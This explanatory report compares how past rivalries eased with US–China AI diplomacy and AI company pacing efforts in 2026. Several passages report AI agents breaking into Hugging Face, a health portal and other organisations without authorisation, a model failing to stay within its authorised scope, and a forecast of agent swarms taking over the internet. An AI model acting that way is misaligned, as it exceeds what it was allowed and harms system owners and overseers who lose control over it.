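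Domestic interests also mattered. The new civilian presidents wanted to reduce the power of their armed forces, which ran much of the secret nuclear work and could use a foreign threat to justify it. Both countries were also deep in debt and needed lenders' goodwill. Ending the competition would help with both problems, even if neither president cared about the other country. The 1980 agreement fits this explanation poorly, because the generals themselves signed it.

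Uranium plants, like AI projects, contain secrets that inspections could expose. In 2004 Brazil put up screens to hide its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from international inspectors. Brazil and the inspectors agreed on checks that did not require a full view of the machines. These checks could work because inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, and how enriched it is. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure what an AI model is for.

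### Four decades of engagement with China

The American policy of engagement with China began with President Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972. It included diplomatic relations from 1979, growing trade, and support for China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. It has an advantage over the other cases as evidence about AI rivalry because it involves the same two states.

In *The China Reckoning* (2018), Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia in the Obama administration, declared American engagement with China a disappointment. They argued that trade had not opened China's economy or politics as Americans had hoped, that American military power had not stopped China from building up its forces and making claims in the South China Sea, and that membership of international institutions had not made China content with the US-led order. They concluded that Washington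 had overestimated its ability to shape China. Both later held senior posts under President Biden, so their verdict had some influence on policy.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston replied in *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019) that such critics had misdescribed the policy's aims. Most officials had mainly wanted China to join international institutions and follow more of their rules, and had not promised that engagement would make it a democracy. In several areas China did what they wanted, for example by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 after decades of denouncing it. Johnston also objected to the idea of a single "rules-based order" that China either accepts or rejects, because China strongly supports some international rules and resists others.

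Both sides can be right because they measure different things. Engagement did not liberalise Chinese politics. Whether it made China less hostile than it would otherwise have been is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how China would have behaved if the United States had kept isolating it. The period after 1972 looks good compared with the one before, when the two countries fought a war in Korea and had almost no trade. But China's break with the Soviet Union and Mao's death in 1976 could also explain the difference.

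In *Social States* (2008), Johnston asked whether Chinese diplomats who took part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000 came to think differently. He distinguished three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy others because they do not yet know what to do. In social influence, they seek approval or avoid shame. In persuasion, they change their minds. Only persuasion changes what someone wants without a reward or penalty from the group.

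Johnston's main example of social influence is the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which China signed in 1996. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve an American advantage in knowledge. China received no obvious material reward for signing. Johnston argues that its leaders did not want to be blamed for wrecking a treaty that most of the world supported. But China gave up less by signing than it may appear, since it has never ratified the treaty and the treaty has never entered into force.

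To study persuasion, he looked at the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security forum. It is a good case because it could neither punish nor pay its members, so material incentives cannot easily explain a change there. Chinese officials joined in 1994 suspecting that other countries would use the forum against China. Within a few years, some of the officials who worked on it were defending multilateral security talks inside their own government, and China was helping to chair meetings on building confidence between armed forces.

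Rush Doshi interprets the same behaviour differently in *The Long Game* (2021), a study of Chinese strategy based largely on Communist Party texts. He argues that China joined Asian institutions to blunt American power, partly by keeping those institutions too weak to constrain China. Both accounts can be true if the diplomats came to believe in the forum while the leaders who sent them were using it. In that case, Johnston found real changes of mind among people who did not set China's aims. The diplomats also had no leader who adopted their ideas, as Gorbachev did for Evangelista's scientists, which is why the scientists succeeded.

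Realists explain the whole period more simply. John Mearsheimer argued in 2021 that American engagement had helped China grow into a rival, and that China had behaved modestly only while it was weak. China did become more assertive as the gap in power narrowed, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. This is the strongest evidence against the hope that forty years of contact will turn a rival into a partner. It is weaker evidence that contact had no effect, since the United States and China avoided war and built up an enormous trade while China was rising fast.

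### Conditions that went with an easing of rivalry

In the late Cold War and in South America, at least one government badly needed to ease the rivalry for domestic reasons. Stalin had no such need in 1946, and China had little once its economy was growing quickly. In the first two cases, the other side also responded before the conciliatory leaders lost power. Reagan was slow to respond to Gorbachev but signed the missile treaty within three years. Self-restraint therefore distinguishes these cases better than Wendt's other three factors.

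The governments that took risks could also survive being wrong about their rivals. Gorbachev could withdraw troops because thousands of nuclear warheads still protected his country, and neither Argentina nor Brazil had nuclear weapons. In 1946, by contrast, Stalin would have had to trust the United States, which already had the bomb, to give it up later. These cases suggest that governments can most easily take risks to signal good intentions when they are already secure.

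Of the conditions under which past rivalries eased, relative power is the least encouraging for the United States and China. Brazil had already outgrown Argentina when their rivalry eased, and the Soviet Union was falling behind the United States, so neither case required a leading power to accept that another might overtake it. Relations between the United States and China were best when both feared the Soviet Union and China was far weaker, and they worsened as China caught up.

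Four cases are too few to show how often rivalries end this way. Even in a random sample, two successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and these cases are not random, since scholars pay most attention to dramatic successes and failures. The conditions also occur in rivalries that did not end. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could both survive being cheated, and they answered each other's concessions with arms agreements, but their relationship had collapsed by 1980. Reciprocation may also be part of the change it is supposed to explain, because a government that returns a rival's concessions has already begun to treat it less like an enemy.

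## What US–China talks on AI have changed

The four views differ on what talks between the United States and China can achieve. Constructivists expect repeated meetings to change how the two governments see each other, and this change should also show outside the talks, for example in how each treats the other's companies. Realists expect agreement only on dangers that threaten both countries, and only through measures that don't change the balance of power. Rationalists think talks matter if they produce information that a hostile government would have kept to itself. On the domestic-interests view, leaders will agree to things that they can announce at home and that place little burden on their companies or agencies.

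All four views allow for a hotline between rivals, so the existence of one is little help in deciding which view is right. The exact terms of the agreement and who reported them matter more. Each government can hold the other to a promise that both describe in the same way, but if only one reports a promise, the other may regard the exchange as polite conversation rather than a commitment.

### Experts first, then officials

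Experts from the two countries discussed AI years before their governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began holding meetings on AI and national security in 2019. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Berkeley's Stuart Russell, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

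Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Scientists can reach agreement more easily than governments because their agreements bind no one. Like the Soviet scientists before Gorbachev, they need a leader who will take up their ideas.

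In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments said afterwards that they had exchanged views on the risks of AI. The Americans also said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two governments announced no agreement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

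At a summit in Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise, and an American official had publicly asked China to match it, so the agreement changed China's public position. China gave up little, since there was no sign that its leaders wanted to let a machine launch missiles. The promise included no means of verification, and TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

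### A dialogue restarts

When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already announced the dialogue. In TAG24's account, only Bessent mentioned a "protocol", which was meant particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The danger of such actors getting these models was easy to explain because Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it.

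The United States and China seem to share an interest in keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals, and even realists expect rivals to act on this kind of interest. But a strict rule against letting non-state actors have powerful models would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models. A Chinese official might see the rule as another American attempt to hold them back.

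The first round of AI talks took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence on AI and does not describe what the two sides discussed. At the end of Xi's subsequent visit to Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also said the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI and continue in November.

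Diplomats and national security officials led the talks in Geneva, but trade negotiators lead the new ones. They meet often, which helps keep the dialogue going, but putting them in charge also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt work on AI safety. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, had suggested after the May summit that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere.

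The two sides seem to want different things from the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up direct alerts for serious incidents. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release. Two days after the speech, a China Daily editorial welcomed dialogue but said it was contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while limiting high-technology exports to China.

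*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the fullest Chinese agenda. It cites an unnamed person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side and lists common standards for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework in which more countries have a say. This is weaker evidence than an official statement, but if the post is accurate, incident reporting is the main item the American and Chinese lists share.

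### What an alert would require

The incident channel does not appear to be working yet. Shortly before the presidents met in Shenzhen, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the countries were still setting it up. Neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. No public report since then describes anyone using it.

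Paul Triolo, the consultant who blames chip controls for China's push to race, told the American broadcaster VOA what the US and China must do before they can alert each other to serious AI incidents. Each government must first require its own AI companies to report such incidents. The two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. A likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, getting into computers in the other country without permission.

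In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar incident was not a deliberate attack.

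A government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. According to OpenAI's report, the company established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese electricity company, Beijing might have spent that week investigating what looked like an American operation, while American officials truthfully denied knowing about it.

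Even a quick message might not be believed, because a government caught in a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. A warning would be much more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything, since a deliberate attacker would lose its access by sending one. Records of what the agents did would also help, although they might reveal a company's secrets. The channel could therefore give each side the kind of evidence rationalists value, but only after someone has used it honestly in a real incident.

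### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

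The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times 2026, citing Xinhua). He had used nearly the same words in July, so they don't show that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentions the military understanding. It therefore rests on an American account of a private conversation, whereas both governments published the 2024 nuclear promise.

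It is also unclear what the understanding would forbid. "Any military decisions" covers every use of AI in war, but "major military actions" leaves out the smaller ones. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. A general who approved a week of drone attacks and let software choose all the targets would comply under the first reading but violate the understanding with every strike under the second.

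Military planners have reasons to prefer the looser reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In September, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A promise to keep humans involved is compatible with all of this if its terms are left undefined.

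The November round of the AI dialogue was apparently separate from the presidents' meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the round would take place on 27 November, and a caption in an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, published in Caixin on 24 November, still listed it as due that month. No public report confirms that it took place, and neither government has announced any results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they are expected to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. They have announced no plans for AI at the summit.

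### One dialogue with two names

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said in September that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing said at the time that it valued Washington's use of the new term, but China's Foreign Ministry calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

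Two months later, Chinese usage had hardly changed. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's record of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi talks about AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng put the phrase in quotation marks when it reported Bessent's speech. The term has spread further in the United States, at least within government. VOA, which the government funds, now uses "SI" in its headlines but explains to readers that it means AI.

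Vocabulary is weak evidence of whether the two countries share an understanding, though a constructivist might hope that shared terms would be an early sign of one. The White House claimed a shared vocabulary, but China did not adopt the term "super intelligence". If Chinese diplomats had used it, they might only have been humouring a president whose goodwill they wanted. Their refusal may have little to do with how they see the United States. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while the Trump administration applies it to AI in general. An agreement on "SI incidents" could therefore cover an ordinary chatbot, or only systems that don't exist yet, and a careful negotiator would avoid the word for that reason alone.

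Agreement on what counts as dangerous would matter more. Yuyuan Tantian argues that if the two countries cannot agree on what a "major risk" is, or which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, they will not be able to coordinate on anything more complicated. Guo and Zhang found that American and Chinese regulators mean different things by the same safety terms, and the two governments also express different fears in public. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI that put the threat to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first, and cyber threats second. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction.

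If a fake video of a Chinese leader, made with an American model, spread online and caused a panic, Beijing might consider it a serious incident and expect an alert. American officials might consider it a matter of free speech that does not belong in the channel. Beijing could then conclude that Washington was hiding incidents, even though both sides had done what they thought they had agreed to. Common definitions would prevent this quarrel, but they would not prove that the two countries were friends, because, as Wendt points out, enemies also need shared ideas, such as how to surrender.

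Chinese sources are changing how they describe the danger of AI. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet with this much authority had used stronger language on the subject. The article may represent only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Still, a senior Chinese source and many American researchers are now describing the same danger, without having agreed on a name for AI.

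### Restrictions during a friendly month

Constructivists will find little evidence in November 2026 that behaviour changed outside the talks. The American rule on renting chips abroad came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders.

China has held back from retaliating, but its reasons need not involve trust. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Xi has an incentive to keep relations with the United States stable because he faces a major party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that China still had "many options".

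In Shenzhen Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. This need not rule out an agreement with China alone. He told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. But the two presidents may still disagree about who should make the rules. Xi has repeatedly asked for rules written jointly by many countries, including at a conference in Shanghai in July and at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in September, and the Chinese agenda for the dialogue includes a similar request.

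Much of the goodwill is personal. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, and that Trump told him they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If Trump is right, the goodwill may not outlast his term, which ends in January 2029. The only change of president so far is not encouraging either, because the Geneva talks had already stalled under Biden and Trump did not revive them for more than a year. The idea of human control did come back in a broader form, so it may outlast the meetings.

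### Changed minds about the danger

Bessent's interview after Shenzhen shows that an American official can support the talks without thinking any better of China. He said that the United States "must stay ahead," called Chinese models dangerous, and said that the promise on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He spoke of China as a rival with whom the United States shares a problem. It would be hard to find evidence in these talks that either government has come to care about the other's success, as a change of identity would involve.

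Beliefs about the other side have not changed much either. Neither government has opened a data centre to inspectors or given up anything that a country seeking dominance would badly want to keep. When the heads of American AI companies proposed a slowdown in September, a China Daily editorial called their proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. Two weeks later the two governments announced the incident channel, so they could agree on that much while suspicion was high.

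Both governments do seem to take AI itself more seriously than before. Bessent announced his protocol after Anthropic had found Mythos too dangerous to release, and the incident channel followed the break-in at Hugging Face. This sequence does not prove causation, and trade gave both presidents a separate reason to keep meeting. But the sequence fits the stag hunt, in which a greater fear of disaster can make cooperation worthwhile even if trust stays the same. On present evidence, the talks are an attempt to manage a shared danger, as both realists and rationalists would expect, and most of that work has not begun.

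Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel, as VOA reported, that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more freedom to approve the discussions. If Chan is right, the talks depend partly on the American lead. If a Chinese model matched the best American one, the talks would face a harder test than the chip rule, because Trump would have to decide whether to keep talking to a country that might win.

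## Whether rivalry among AI companies can be changed

American AI companies operate under a government that can suspend or delay their models, while the United States and China exist under anarchy, with no authority above them that can do the same. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that federal officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

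In other ways companies are less free than states. Investors can stop funding a company that falls behind, and customers can move to a rival. A company that runs out of money closes, while weak states usually survive. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. So executives might be unable to stop racing even after changing their minds about it. A law could slow all the companies down without first changing their executives' minds.

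### Companies founded on distrust

Much of the rivalry began with people who feared that someone else would build AI badly. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known company working towards AGI, in 2014. Altman, Musk and several researchers launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

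The founders soon distrusted each other too. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded Musk that they had set out to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and objected that his proposed company structure could make Musk the dictator. Musk left the board the next year. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a few months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

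OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. If every company made this promise and they all agreed on who was most careful, the race would end. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and people who start a company because they distrust the existing ones seldom agree on that. OpenAI has never announced that a rival qualifies. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence its effects.

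Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), they hoped that a company that built AI carefully could make the whole industry safer, because others would copy its published safety methods and compete for the staff it attracted. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He thinks it works best for the leading company but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

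Altman's email, the Charter and Amodei's essay all argue that somebody will build advanced AI, that others would build it less carefully, and that careful people must therefore build it too and stay near the front. People who make this argument can together produce a race that none of them wanted, even if they are all sincere.

Suppose the founders of a new company think the existing leader has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and that they would have a 5% chance. If joining gives them an even chance of finishing first, they expect to cut the overall risk to 10%. But a new competitor may make everyone hurry. If hurrying adds 10 percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk rises to 20%, which by the founders' own estimates is worse than if they had stayed out. The leader may meanwhile think the newcomers are the careless ones, and speed up to stay ahead of them. Both companies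 may be sincere, although at least one is wrong about which is more careless.

Constructivists can point out that these companies defined themselves against each other from the beginning, so each founder's self-image as the careful one depended on a comparison with someone careless. Rationalists would say that the founders mostly disagreed about facts, such as how careful Google was, and that outside inspection could settle some of these disagreements.

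### From a dropped pledge to a call for restraint

Anthropic's safety policy used to require the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is direct evidence that competition limited what even a company founded on caution would do alone.

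On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Willison later counted 1,324. Micah Carroll of OpenAI said he feared an international race to the bottom in which "we will all lose together" (Deseret News, 2026). The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it committed them to little, since it asked for a way to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

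Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said Anthropic would give evaluators this access without waiting for others to act.

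Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later said that companies could hold back what they developed but that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed a version of the idea, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On his view, each company can judge when to wait without having to trust its competitors.

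On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the one-page text as legally unenforceable, although the signatories accepted that its measures might later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text does not name a common auditor or a testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". None of the measures limits how fast a company may develop new models,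 which helps explain why both Meta's Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Amodei could sign.

### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

States can agree by treaty to limit their AI programmes, but American companies that made a similar agreement might be breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown this way, and that a defence based on safety would then be unlikely to succeed.

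How a court treats an agreement under antitrust law depends heavily on its wording and structure. If companies promise to slow down together, a court may call it a naked restraint. If they invest jointly in safety research and each still sets its own timetable, a court is more likely to weigh the agreement's benefits against its harms. An existing statute on cooperative research gives companies only partial protection. In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei acknowledged the problem and mentioned government mediation or a waiver of the antitrust rules.

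The obstacle exists because competition pushes companies to spend heavily on new models and keep prices down, and an agreed slowdown would let them spend less and charge more. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

Two legal routes remain. Congress can impose the same limit on every company, or one company can act alone and hope that others copy it. American law generally allows competitors to imitate each other as long as they have not agreed to do so. Amodei's Race to the Top relies on this kind of imitation.

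### What the companies had done by December

OpenAI slowed down first, because of its own accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also temporarily halted work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, but began releasing it in early September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that the company had again paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI would have had reason to take all these steps even if it had no competitors.

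Anthropic's first pauses were similar. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

By 15 October Anthropic had also admitted six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's findings on risks and incidents but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have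 less favourable terms. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, has a narrower task and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, and that they may publicly explain the limits on their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.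 Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz called the four organisations good picks but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the plan does not meet Altman's commitment.

Altman was responding to a rival when he made his promise, since it came within hours of Amodei's essay and used nearly the same words. The reason for the agreements that followed is less clear. OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. California also sued OpenAI that week, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.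 The lawsuit cannot have started the process, because OpenAI had been negotiating with evaluators since at least October. The attack on Hugging Face had also given OpenAI a reason to admit outsiders, and METR staff had already spent six days on site investigating the attack.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wants the extra time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a frontier model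 before using it in research on its successors, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and no rival had made a similar delay that he could have been responding to. The delay is therefore the closest the companies came in 2026 to freely choosing restraint. Outsiders cannot tell from an announcement whether the model would have been ready for training in November anyway, although METR's staff might be able to.

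*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on Freedom Bunker, a website opposed to Amodei's proposals, reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. The hold is recent, as Anthropic was still releasing stronger models earlier in the autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2. Its competitors do not seem to have followed. According to the same article, Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

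### Four explanations

Little of this suggests that the companies see one another differently. Amodei says that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same today", which gives the company a reason to stay in the lead. No company has offered to stop competing and help a safer rival, as OpenAI once promised in its Charter. A company that had come to care about its rivals' success might postpone a release while one of them was struggling after an accident. OpenAI was in that position in August, when Anthropic was preparing Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September.

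A higher estimate of the danger explains the companies' move toward restraint better than greater trust does. In February Anthropic's policy was not to pause without a significant lead, but by September its chief executive wanted everyone to slow down. Its competitors had done nothing in those months to earn more trust, but their AI agents and Anthropic's had broken into other people's computers. In the stag hunt, a greater shared danger makes restraint worthwhile even if trust doesn't increase. OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation particularly well because they came so soon after its findings about its own models.

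The new estimates may still be wrong. Amodei predicted that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he drew this conclusion from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off its safeguards.

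Anthropic's delay is also consistent with the policy it adopted in February, because a company that leads has room to wait. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic does give something up by delaying. The delay shows what Anthropic will give up while it leads, but waiting while six months behind would be much stronger evidence that its interests had changed.

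Staff and governments have also pressed the companies. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere, so an executive who ignores a letter with more than a thousand signatures risks losing some researchers. Four days before Amodei's essay, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had attracted wide attention with posts warning that AI development was speeding up dangerously. Pressure probably explains some of the timing and terms of what the companies did. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations. Both companies had signed the same accord and had staff who signed the letter, so pressure alone does not explain why they then gave their evaluators such different terms.

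Critics who suspect a commercial motive mostly accept that Amodei may mean what he says. Il Foglio says his plan would raise rivals' costs, because a limit that Anthropic places on itself becomes an advantage once the state extends it to everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that large companies can afford compliance and start-ups cannot. It also questions the independence of METR. METR takes no money from AI companies but has received some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister. Amodei was at the Nasdaq on 19 November ahead of Anthropic's expected share listing. The listing is another possible motive, because investors may like both a company that seems responsible and rules that keep out new competitors.

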